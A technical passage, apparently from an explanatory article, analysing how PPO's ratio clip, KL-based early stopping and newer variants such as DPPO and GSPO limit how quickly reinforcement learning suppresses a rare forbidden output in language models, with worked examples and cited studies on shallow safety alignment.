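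- **Advantage of −100.** Refusing has an advantage of 1.0101 and ends with a probability of almost 1, at a ratio of about 1.0101. This requires λ = 1.0101 − 0.1 × ln 1.0101 = 1.0091. The floor gives way, and the optimal ratio is e^(−10.09), or about 0.00004.

Between these cases the ratio falls smoothly.

| Advantage of complying | Advantage of refusing | Optimal ratio of complying |
|---|---|---|
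| −1 | 0.010 | 0.8 |
| −2.2 | 0.022 | 0.8 |
| −5 | 0.051 | 0.61 |
| −10 | 0.101 | 0.37 |
| −30 | 0.303 | 0.049 |
| −100 | 1.010 | 0.00004 |

Without the clip, the same objective would lower the forbidden output's probability to 0.00004 at an advantage of −1. Below the floor, the clip has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by the output's old probability, in this case 0.01. Rarer outputs therefore need a heavier penalty to get past the floor. The threshold is an advantage of about −2.2 for an old probability of 0.01, about −22 for 0.001, and about −22,000 for one in a million.

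Liu also solved the problem without a KL penalty, which is closer to how most code implements PPO. With β = 0, an action's optimal ratio is zero whenever λ exceeds its *A*⁺. In the two-action case, λ equals the advantage of refusing, which is positive for any penalty, so the best policy never complies, whether the advantage of complying is −1 or −100. Once the forbidden action's probability is below the floor, its own samples no longer change the objective, but moving more probability to refusing still raises the objective slightly, so by this calculation the clip does not limit suppression.

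Both results depend on how training computes the advantages. Liu shows that adding the same constant to every advantage, which is harmless for the ordinary policy gradient, generally changes the optimum of the clipped objective. If a developer used the raw rewards, 0 for refusing and −100 for complying, refusing would have an advantage of 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal ratio would then be 0.8 however large the penalty. Rescaling the advantages to a standard deviation of 1 also makes the optimal ratio independent of the penalty's size. In the batch of 100, complying would have an advantage of about −9.95 and each refusal about 0.10, giving an optimal ratio of about 0.37.

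An unreliable grader makes it harder for the forbidden output's probability to fall past the floor, because any samples the grader rewards push that probability back up when the ratio is below the floor. Suppose the output has an advantage of +1 in a tenth of its appearances, so that *A*⁺ is 0.1. For the same *p*, β and ε, its average advantage would then have to be below about −12, instead of −2.2, for its probability to fall past the floor.

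#### Why training may stop far short of it

A few gradient steps may not come near this optimum. Liu notes that optimisation starts at a ratio of 1 and tends to stay in a moderate range, and the 1% push from the refusals shows how slow the approach can be. Noise can also easily outweigh the refusals' advantage. In the example, that advantage is 0.0101 per answer, so a critic that overestimated the prompt's value by 0.02 would make it negative. Training would then make refusing slightly less likely, which would work against the suppression of complying.

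The optimum therefore shows what the objective permits, and the number and size of the steps determine how close a training run gets to it. When a language model takes four steps on each batch, the refusals' push on a rare output is negligible at ordinary penalties. Raising the penalty a hundredfold makes the push noticeable, but at that penalty an unrestrained first step has already had a much larger effect.

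### Outputs missing from the batch

PPO computes a ratio only for actions that the old policy sampled. For a language model, that means one token at each position of each answer, out of tens of thousands of possible tokens. An output with a probability of 0.001 is absent from about 94% of batches of 64 answers. In those batches, its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other outputs.

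Wang and colleagues proved that PPO doesn't guarantee a trust region. With at least three possible actions, the policy can keep the sampled action's ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε while the probability of another action goes to zero. The KL divergence from the old policy then goes to infinity.

This loophole can be useful for suppressing a forbidden output. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.899, asks for confirmation with probability 0.1 and wipes the database with probability 0.001. The batch contains no wipes, and the grader scores refusing above asking. If one iteration of training raises refusing to 0.95 and the other two shrink in proportion, the probability of a wipe halves to about 0.0005, even though the ratio for refusing is only 1.06 and there was no penalty for wiping. If the grader had scored asking above refusing, the wipe might have become more probable, and nothing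 in the loss would have opposed the rise until a wipe appeared in a later batch.

Xie and colleagues object that the theorem considers an extreme case with a single data point, whereas PPO trains on large batches. Averaged over enough samples, the distance of the ratios from 1 does measure how far the whole distribution has moved. This is a fair defence of PPO's stability in general, but a weak one for rare outputs, because removing an action with a probability of 0.001 moves only 0.001 of the total probability and would barely change the average.

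### Ratios in control experiments

Three groups measured how far ratios move in simulated control tasks, mostly robots with several joints. An action in these tasks is a set of continuous numbers drawn from a bell curve, so the ratio compares probability densities, which can change sharply when the curve narrows. If training reduces the standard deviation by 20%, the ratio for a sample three standard deviations from the centre falls to about 0.1. The ratio for a sample at the centre rises to 1.25 for each joint, or about 6 for a robot with eight joints.

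Engstrom and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated humanoid with ε = 0.2, ten epochs per iteration and networks with two layers of 64 units. At regular intervals they recorded the largest ratio in the training data and the average KL divergence between successive policies. The largest ratios consistently exceeded 1.2, both in the full version of PPO and in a version with only the core algorithm. The average KL divergence, however, stayed at levels comparable to the limit of 0.07 that they used for TRPO. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) also makes clear that a small KL divergence keeps ratios close to one for most state-action pairs, but not for all.

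Engstrom and colleagues also trained agents without any clip. On the humanoid, PPO averaged 831 without clipping and 806 with it, which is within the margin of error. The scores without and with clipping were 2,371 and 2,513 on a hopping robot, and 2,867 and 3,292 on a two-legged walker. They conclude that there is little difference, though the unclipped version was clearly worse on the walker. Each version had its own tuned settings, and the policy learning rates for the unclipped version were about an eighth to a fifth of those for standard PPO. The smaller steps probably helped limit how much the policy changed, as the clip is meant to do.

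Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Engstrom and colleagues about removing the clip. In Wang's experiments, performance collapsed on all tasks both without the clip and with ε raised to 0.6. The disagreement may arise because Engstrom and colleagues searched for settings that suited the unclipped version, whereas Wang and colleagues describe their own changes as arbitrary enlargement of the range. Either way, the clip does restrain the policy under typical settings, since Wang and colleagues found much larger maximum ratios when they loosened or removed it.

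Even with ε = 0.2, clipping restrained the ratios only loosely. Wang and colleagues ran PPO on six robotics tasks with ten random seeds each and recorded the ratios at the end of every iteration. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on all the tasks according to one passage of the paper, and on almost all according to another. Xie and colleagues cite the same paper for ratios as high as 40, but in its expanded version a value of 40 appears as the KL divergence of the variant with ε = 0.6, so 4 is the safer figure.

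Only one of the three groups reported how low the ratios went. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot called Ant with a learning rate that declined to zero over the run. With ε = 0.1, the value at which PPO performed best, ratios ranged from about 0.007 to about 4.48. The floor was 0.9, so at least one sampled action lost more than 99% of its probability density within one iteration. With ε and the learning-rate schedule fixed, the range widened as they increased the number of epochs. Their listed settings allow up to 20 epochs on batches of 2,048 samples divided into groups of 32, which is as many as 1,280 gradient steps before the old policy is replaced. They later replaced the clip with a rule that ends each iteration early once the ratios have moved too far on average.

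| Source | Task | ε | Ratios recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | Humanoid | 0.2 | Largest | Consistently above 1.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Six robotics tasks | 0.2 | Largest | Above 4 on all or almost all tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | Same six tasks | 0.2 | Share outside the range, both sides | Over 30% on three tasks |
| Sun and colleagues | Ant | 0.1 | Smallest and largest | About 0.007 and 4.48 |

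The largest ratios are weak evidence about suppression because they show only that actions can become far more probable than the clip range suggests. The smallest ratio on Ant is the direct evidence that a probability can fall far past the floor, but Sun and colleagues did not report whether that action had a negative advantage. It may have been a good action that lost density because the bell curve moved or narrowed.

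These experiments also differ from language-model training in ways that affect the size of the overshoot. The networks were small, the results date from before 2023, and most runs reused each batch far more often than language-model developers do. Momentum and other samples have much less time to push a ratio down over four gradient steps than over several hundred. But reuse seems to matter in language models too. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) found in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* that the share of clipped ratios rose as they trained longer on each batch.

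## Early stopping on average divergence

Some PPO programs, including OpenAI's tutorial code, also limit the average change in the policy over a whole batch. During each round of updates, they estimate the average KL divergence between the old policy and the model in training, and they take no more gradient steps on that batch if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In OpenAI's code, the default target is 0.01, and the documentation gives 0.01 and 0.05 as usual values. Stopping doesn't reverse the step that crossed the threshold, so a very large first step keeps its full effect.

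For a single state, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

Each action's change counts in proportion to its old probability, so a large relative change in a rare action adds little.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Calculating the divergence exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, but PPO code often stores only the probability of the token that the old policy sampled. Sampled tokens appear in proportion to their old probabilities, so the average of −log *r* over the batch estimates the divergence. According to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), OpenAI's older Baselines library calculates its "approxkl" figure this way, but only for debugging.

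This estimate can miss changes in the policy because increases and decreases in token probability cancel. A token with a ratio of 0.8 contributes +0.223 and one with a ratio of 1.25 contributes −0.223, so a batch with equal numbers of both would give an estimate of zero even though every token's probability had changed.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, removed most of this noise by adding *r* − 1 to each term:

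$$(r - 1) - \log r$$

The extra term, *r* − 1, averages zero under the old policy because the old and new probabilities both sum to 1, so it leaves the expected value unchanged. It also makes every contribution zero or positive, because log *r* never exceeds *r* − 1.

| Ratio | −log *r* | (*r* − 1) − log *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.223 | 0.027 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
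| 0.01 | 4.605 | 3.615 |

Schulman compared the estimators on two normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005. The standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true divergence for −log *r* and 1.42 times for the corrected version. Averaged over the 4,000 samples that Spinning Up collects per round by default, the typical error is about 0.0016 with −log *r* and 0.0001 with the correction. When the true divergence was 0.5, the standard deviations were nearly equal, at 2 and 1.7 times the true value. A stopping threshold of 0.01 is much closer to 0.005 than to 0.5, so a program that uses −log *r* may stop a step or two early or late by chance.

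These calculations assume that the samples did not influence the new policy, but PPO trains the new policy on them. If training raised the probability of every sampled token by 10%, the average of −log *r* would be −0.095, and a stopping rule based on it would never trigger. The corrected estimate would be +0.0047. Real batches also contain penalised tokens, so the error should be smaller, but only the corrected estimate is guaranteed not to be negative.

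### What one forbidden token adds

In a batch of 100,000 tokens, a single forbidden token whose ratio has fallen to the clipping floor of 0.8 adds 0.0000022 to the average of −log *r* and 0.00000023 to the corrected estimate. Both amounts are far below the early-stopping threshold, whether it is set at 0.01 or 0.015. Even if the token had fallen to a hundredth of its old probability, it would add less than 0.00005 to either estimate.

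Tokens at a ratio of 0.8 would trigger the stop by themselves only if the batch contained about 4,500 of them under −log *r*, or about 43,000 under the corrected estimate. In practice, the other tokens therefore determine when the round ends, and the push on the forbidden token ends at the same time.

Early stopping can end the round well before the clip takes effect. In the two-action example, the penalised sample took seven steps to fall below the clip floor, finishing at a ratio of 0.781. If changes elsewhere in the batch end the round after three steps, the ratio is still 0.893. A penalty twice as large would bring it to 0.804 in the same three steps.

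A heavier penalty may also shorten the round, because it changes weights that other outputs share. If the probabilities of those outputs change a lot, the average divergence reaches the threshold sooner. In a batch where little else changes, the round runs to its full length and only the clip restrains the penalised sample.

### A KL limit compared with a ratio limit

A KL limit enforced exactly in each state would treat rare and common actions very differently from the way the clip does. Cutting an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.00001, a hundredfold reduction, produces a divergence of about 0.0036. Cutting it from 0.9 to 0.72 produces a divergence of about 0.098, although the ratio is 0.8 and standard PPO would permit the change.

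The table below gives the divergence when an action's probability ratio reaches the clip's lower bound, and the lowest ratio that a KL limit of 0.01 would allow. Both values hold if the remaining actions keep their relative proportions.

| Old probability | KL at a ratio of 0.8 | Lowest ratio with KL at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.00023 | 0.16 |
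| 0.001 | 0.000023 | 0.000017 |

The KL limit is stricter than the clip for actions with an old probability above about 0.31 and looser for those below it. For an action at 0.001, it would permit a reduction of about 60,000-fold in one round. A stopping rule on the batch average is even looser for a rare output, because the position where the output appears is averaged with many others.

### Stopping on the average ratio

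Sun and colleagues dropped the clip and kept only a stopping rule in Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO). ESPO trains on the plain reweighted objective. After each epoch it calculates the average of |*r* − 1| over the samples, and it ends the round when that average exceeds 0.25. They justify this by showing that true performance improves by at least the reweighted advantage minus a constant times the average of |*r* − 1|.

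The square of the average deviation is at most twice the KL divergence, so a KL divergence of 0.01 implies an average deviation of at most 0.14. A round that stops on KL at 0.01 will therefore usually end before the average deviation reaches ESPO's threshold of 0.25.

A forbidden token affects this average as little as it affects the KL estimate. In a batch of 100,000, it adds 0.000002 at a ratio of 0.8, and would add only 0.00001 if training had removed it completely. But without the clip, the token's penalty keeps lowering its ratio until the round ends. In the two-action example, 20 epochs of unclipped steps would lower the ratio to about 0.56, while the clipped sample would still be at 0.781.

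The published comparisons use simulated robots, with five runs per task. ESPO outperformed PPO by a wide margin on four tasks, including the humanoid. Adding KL stopping at 0.01 to clipped PPO also improved scores considerably on four tasks. In the tasks with plotted ratios, both stopping rules kept the ratios well bounded. Stopping probably restrains individual ratios by reducing the number of steps, which would also mean fewer reductions in a penalised output's probability each round.

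When several machines share the training, ESPO uses the smallest of their average deviations, so a machine whose samples include a heavily penalised output cannot end the round by itself.

### Divergence tests for individual tokens

Language-model researchers have recently also used divergence to replace the ratio in the clip itself. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. This distance equals half the average of |*r* − 1| under the old policy, so the clip's test on a single token is a noisy one-sample estimate of it. They argue that this estimate works badly with large vocabularies. For example, a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808 and stays inside the clip range, although almost a fifth of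 the total probability has moved. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves less than 1% of the total probability but gives a ratio of 100, which triggers the clip.

DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization) keeps the reweighted objective but blocks a token's gradient when both the update would move the token's probability away from its old value and the divergence exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the divergence is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability and the threshold is 0.15.

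For a penalised token this has a striking consequence. A token cannot lose more probability than it had, so if its old probability was below 0.15, the simplest version of DPPO never blocks its penalty. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, make the comparison with PPO explicit by rewriting DPPO's limit as a ratio limit, where δ is the threshold:

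$$|r - 1| \le \frac{\delta}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

With δ = 0.15, the floor on the ratio is 0.83 for a token with an old probability of 0.9, which is tighter than PPO's. The floor drops to 0.8 at an old probability of 0.75 and 0.25 at 0.2, and there is no floor below 0.15. The throttling argument therefore doesn't apply to rare tokens under this version of DPPO. A variant that limits KL divergence to 0.05 does have a floor for rare tokens, but it is only about 0.0025 for a token with an old probability of 0.01.

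#### Evidence about large cuts

Qi and colleagues also tested which updates make training unstable. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach perfect accuracy. With no limit on updates, performance collapsed. Blocking updates only on penalised tokens whose probability had already dropped by at least 0.5 prevented the collapse, but raising the cut-off to 0.8 did not.

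At most 0.5% of updates were of this harmful kind. Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalising a high-probability token damages what the model has learned. Their evidence covers one small model, but it suggests that the harm comes from removing a lot of probability at once. A forbidden token's probability cannot fall by 0.5 if it starts at 0.001, so a limit can prevent these updates without restricting that token. But if the model produces a forbidden token most of the time, DPPO would limit the fall in its probability more tightly than PPO does.

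Because of numerical differences, the program that generates answers and the program that trains can also calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights. Qi and colleagues found that the resulting ratios were highly volatile for low-probability tokens. A forbidden token could therefore have a ratio below 0.8 before training has changed anything, and PPO would discard its penalty. DPPO would keep the penalty because the absolute difference in probability stays small.

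#### When other tokens block the penalty

DPPO can also measure divergence over the 20 most probable tokens plus the sampled one. This better measures how far the policy has moved, but it makes the penalty on a forbidden token depend on the other tokens considered at that position. If the probability of the model's preferred token has changed a lot, the divergence exceeds the threshold and DPPO blocks the penalty on any forbidden token whose ratio is below 1, even if the forbidden token's own probability has barely changed.

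Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, go a step further and change the test of direction too. Instead of checking whether the token's own ratio is moving away from 1, their method predicts whether the next step will increase the divergence. For a step that raises token *k*, the rate of change is

$$\dot D = (\pi_k - \mu_k) + \sum_i \pi_i(\mu_i - \pi_i)$$

where μ is the old policy and π the current one. For a penalised token the step goes the other way, so the method blocks it when this quantity is negative and the divergence is over the threshold.

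The sum can outweigh a rare token's own term. Suppose training has raised the preferred token from 0.6 to 0.8 and a forbidden token from 0.001 to 0.0015, while the remaining tokens together fell from 0.399 to 0.1985. Treating those remaining tokens as one, the divergence is about 0.106, above a threshold of 0.05, and the rate of change is about −0.12. Although the forbidden token has become 50% more probable, the method would block the penalty because lowering its probability would also raise that of the preferred token, which has already risen too far. Standard PPO and DPPO would both apply the penalty. Zhou and colleagues report better training results with their test, but they evaluated general performance, not the removal of particular tokens.

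#### Smooth limits and limits along the answer

Yao and colleagues replace DPPO's sudden cut-off with a gradual one. Their objective, DRPO, multiplies the push on a token by

$$1 - \frac{|\pi - \mu|}{\delta}$$

when the update moves the token away from its old probability. With δ = 0.15, a token that started at 0.001 keeps at least 99% of its push, however far it falls. The method that Xie and colleagues proposed in *Simple Policy Optimization* has the same form but uses |*r* − 1|/ε in place of |π − μ|/δ. At ε = 0.2 its multiplier is zero when the ratio reaches 0.8 and −1.5 when the ratio is 0.5, so training would push the forbidden token's probability back up. Both methods scale their restraint with the size of the advantage, so a heavier penalty doesn't change the point at which the push ends.

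In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set stricter limits on changes to early tokens, because those changes affect everything that follows, and add a budget for the average divergence of the tokens so far. If the early tokens use up that budget, the method can block the penalty on a forbidden token near the end. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes excluding an entire answer from training if any token in it violates the limit. If that answer contained the forbidden output, training would lose its only penalty for that occurrence.

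Per-token tests seem to be more important than batch-wide stopping in current language-model training. In their stability experiments, Qi and colleagues used the verl library and took four gradient steps on each batch of 512 answers. Their general formula covers six training methods, including GRPO, and allows for a per-token test but not a stopping rule. With so few steps, a stopping rule can prevent few updates, though it could still matter for systems that reuse each batch many times.

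### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The KL penalty toward the reference model has a different purpose. It lowers the reward by a multiple of the current policy's distance from that model. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods k1 k2 k3 in RLHF* explains that programs estimate this distance with the three formulas Schulman compared, and that methods such as DAPO omit the penalty.

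The clip and early stopping both start afresh in each iteration. A forbidden output that loses only 11% of its probability in one round can lose another 11% in a later one, so these limits slow removal without setting a final level. The reference model never changes, so its penalty does set one. If β is the weight of the KL penalty and *R* is the reward, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty satisfies

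$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

Here the size of the grader's penalty determines the forbidden output's final probability. Suppose the reference model gives the output a probability of 0.001, every other answer scores 0, and β is 1. With a score of −1, the probability would settle at about 0.00037, and further rounds would not lower it. With a score of −10, it would settle near 0.000000045. The reference penalty also slows the approach to these values, because it pulls the probability up more strongly the further it falls below the reference level.

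## One token or a whole completion

PPO and GRPO clip the ratio of each sampled token separately, but a developer usually wants to forbid a whole completion, or every completion that does a certain thing. A completion's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so how much one iteration can lower the completion's probability depends on how many of its tokens lose probability.

### One sentence, two extremes

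Suppose a shop's assistant must never promise a refund on old goods, and a customer asks for one on an old kettle. Once in 1,000 answers, the assistant writes, "Yes, we will refund the full price of your kettle to your card within five working days." This completion has 20 tokens if each word, each punctuation mark and the end-of-answer marker counts as one token.

At one extreme, every token has the same probability, about 0.71. If training lowers every token's ratio to the floor of 0.8, the 20-token completion's ratio is 0.8^20, or about 0.012. The completion loses about 99% of its probability in a single iteration, although each token loses only a fifth. A 50-token completion would keep about 0.0014% of its original probability.

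At the other extreme, "Yes" has a probability of 0.001 and every later token is nearly certain. Lowering "Yes" to the floor takes the whole sentence's probability from 0.001 to 0.0008, a 20% reduction in one iteration.

The exponent is the number of tokens whose probability training lowers, which can be far smaller than the completion's length because a penalty barely lowers the probability of near-certain tokens. In the two-action example, the push was proportional to 1 minus the action's probability. With the same step size, a token at probability 0.001 passes the floor in seven steps, one at 0.71 needs about 48, and one at 0.99 needs about 2,500.

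| Steps on the same batch | Completion's ratio if "Yes" decides | Completion's ratio if all 20 tokens are unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| About 48 | 0.78 | About 0.01 |

These figures are based on each token's probability changing independently, which does not happen in a real network. Still, with about four steps, as is common for language models, the two extremes are much closer than 0.8 and 0.8^20 suggest.

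### Which tokens count

Much of the drop in the sentence's probability at the first extreme comes from rewording. Suppose that after "refund the" the model gives "full" a probability of 0.7, and "whole" and "entire" share the remaining 0.3. Lowering "full" to 0.56 raises the combined probability of the other two to 0.44, and the model still promises the refund. Similar cuts across many tokens make the exact sentence very rare, while refund promises stay about as common as before. To make the promise itself rarer, training has to lower the probability of a token at which the model could still have answered without promising a refund.

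Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let *h*ₜ be the harm that the model's answer will cause on average, given its tokens up to position *t*. The gradient of expected harm is then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Young calls the last position that still affects the harm the harm horizon. Before it, a position's contribution is at most proportional to the square root of its "harm information", the amount of variance in harm that its token resolves.

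Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.002, and half of the answers that begin with it promise a refund while the other half offer a repair. Expected harm is 0.001 before the answer starts, 0.5 after "Yes", and then 1 after "refund" or 0 after "repair". Each of the two choices accounts for about half of the variance in harm. If "Yes" and "refund" both fall to the clipping floor of 0.8 times their old probabilities, the probability of a promise falls to 0.8², or 64% of its old value, and the other 18 tokens do not lower it further.

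A model that has memorised an exact string, such as a leaked password, is usually unsure only at the start of it, so again a few tokens determine whether the model produces it. The 0.8^20 calculation therefore usually suits exact strings no better, even though no other wording is equivalent.

### Where safety training changes probabilities

Measurements of trained models also mostly suggest that a few tokens determine whether a model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. The KL divergence between each pair of models was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. On the same requests, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

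In models without safety training, the opening of an answer also largely determined whether the answer was harmful. When the researchers started the base Llama model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They argue that reinforcement learning does little to change later tokens, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful continuation for the grader to penalise.

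Later studies largely confirm the pattern and offer explanations for it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute it to a training signal that weakens over the course of the answer. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found that the difference between preferred and rejected answers in training data often lies in the early tokens.

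*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a base model is nearly certain how an answer continues after its first tokens, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) mainly change those first tokens. The paper's measurements support a weaker version of the premise. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token in a given answer rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues consider this high for ordinary language, because many continuations mean the same thing. A penalty can still take a good deal of probability from a token at 0.5, but much of it would go to synonyms.

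None of these studies isolates clipped reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) comes closer, though its models were trained on mathematics, not refusals. It compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by DAPO and GRPO. More than 83% of token positions had almost no change after DAPO, and more than 98% after GRPO. The changes were largest at the start of answers, with a smaller rise at the end, and individual answers also had large changes at scattered points in between. Probability mostly moved among tokens that were already likely, which fits the worry about synonyms.

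The deciding token need not be the first one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a request before deciding whether to answer, and reports that the divergence between the model's aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

In models that reason at length, harm can also begin at many points. *SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with a reward that covers the reasoning as well as the final answer, because a model can reveal harmful details while working towards a refusal. The probabilities of these alternatives add rather than multiply, so if harm could begin at any of 100 places and each became 20% less likely, the total would also fall by about 20%.

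### How the penalty reaches the tokens

PPO's critic estimates the answer's final score after each token, and a token's advantage is roughly the change in that estimate. Suppose a refund promise scores −100 and other answers score 0. The model starts its answer with "Yes" one time in 1,000, and it promises a refund only when it does so. An accurate critic would predict −0.1 before the answer and −100 after "Yes". The advantage of "Yes" is then −99.9 and the later tokens have an advantage of 0, so training lowers only the probability of "Yes".

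GRPO gives all 20 tokens the advantage of the whole answer, −99.9 before any rescaling. Liu and Chen illustrate the effect with two answers that differ only in their last token. The eight shared tokens get a positive advantage in the correct answer and a negative one in the wrong answer. This noise averages out over many samples, including samples of the refund promise. Every wording after "Yes" ends in the same penalty, so the updates against "full", "whole" and "entire" cancel on average, as Young's theorem implies. If the promise occurs only once in a batch, the noise can't average out, and training lowers the probabilities of "kettle" and "card" along with that of "Yes".

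PPO with an inaccurate critic can do worse than GRPO. If refund promises are so rare that the critic still predicts −0.1 after "Yes", the whole prediction error appears at the final token, when the score arrives. PPO usually passes part of this error back through generalised advantage estimation, which multiplies it by a constant λ for each token of distance. With λ = 0.95, a "Yes" 19 tokens from the end gets an advantage of about −38. An opening "Yes" in a 500-token answer would get an advantage close to zero.

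GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, notes that this favours short answers. The deciding token in a forbidden 500-token answer therefore gets a twenty-fifth of the push it would get in a 20-token answer. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token counts equally in long and short answers. Lian also describes GTPO, a variant that brings back a learned value function to give each token its own advantage.

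### Other wordings of the same promise

The assistant could also open with "Certainly" or "Of course". Lowering "Yes" from 0.001 to 0.0008 raises the probability of each of these openings by only 0.02%, if the other first words share the freed probability in proportion to their current probabilities. If five equally likely openings lead to a refund promise and a batch contains one of them, lowering that opening to the floor reduces their combined probability by 4%.

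Shared weights may do the rest. A small step that penalises one answer, *y*, changes the log-probability of another, *y*′, by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y') \approx -\eta\,|A|\;\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y') \big\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate. Overlapping gradients therefore lower both probabilities, as with the two wordings of the database command. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement, and treat it as a problem in training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For paraphrases of a forbidden output it is useful. If the other four openings each change half as much as "Yes" in log-probability, they reach a ratio of 0.89 when "Yes" reaches 0.8, and the total falls by about 12% instead of 4%.

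The unsampled wordings have no ratio to clip, but the pressure on them comes mainly from the sampled answer and ends when that answer reaches its floor. A heavier penalty therefore suppresses them more only if it lowers the sampled answer's probability further. The overlap also affects harmless answers that resemble the forbidden one. A customer who bought the kettle last week may be entitled to a refund, and a model that has learned to avoid promising refunds may refuse that one too, unless the batch also contains legitimate promises with good scores.

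### Clipping the whole completion

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, moved the clip from the token to the answer. They developed GSPO on Alibaba's Qwen team, arguing that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, which in GRPO is the entire answer. Its ratio is

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

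where *x* is the prompt and *T* the number of tokens in the answer *y*. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the root, a few tokens could make the ratio swing wildly, and a clip at 20% would let the whole completion lose only 20% however many tokens it had.

Because changes average out over an answer, *s* stays very close to 1 and GSPO needs a far narrower clip range. Zheng and colleagues let *s* range from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 below and 0.27 above for GRPO's ratio. A penalised answer stops contributing to the gradient once *s* is below 0.9997, which happens when the probability of the whole completion falls below 0.9997^*T* times its old value.

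| Tokens in the answer | Token clip, all tokens at the floor | Token clip, one deciding token | GSPO, whole completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.8 | 0.994 |
| 50 | 0.000014 | 0.8 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 5,000 | Practically 0 | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The 20-token refund promise therefore reaches GSPO's floor after losing 0.6% of its probability. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, a single deciding token can lose less probability under GSPO's floor than under GRPO's when the answer is shorter than about 744 tokens, and more when it is longer. In a 5,000-token answer, that token could lose 78% of its probability before its penalty stopped.

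For short answers, the floor can end an answer's contribution after one step, but it doesn't limit how far that step goes. In the example, one ordinary step lowers "Yes" by 4%, which already puts *s* at 0.998, well below the floor, so the answer contributes nothing more in that iteration. A heavier penalty can still lower "Yes" by more in that first step.

The greater risk is that the penalty has no effect. Zheng and colleagues split each batch into four parts and take a gradient step on each. If the refund promise is in the last part, three steps on other answers come first, and GSPO discards the penalty if those steps lower the promise's probability by 0.6%. Numerical differences between the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model could have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to tolerate these differences because it uses the likelihood of the whole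 sequence, but averaging over 20 tokens offers much less protection than averaging over thousands.

In experiments on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GSPO clipped a share of tokens two orders of magnitude larger than GRPO did, yet it trained more efficiently on mathematics and programming. Discarding many samples does little harm when thousands of others provide the same training signal. It could do much more harm when a batch contains the forbidden output only once, but these experiments didn't test that case.

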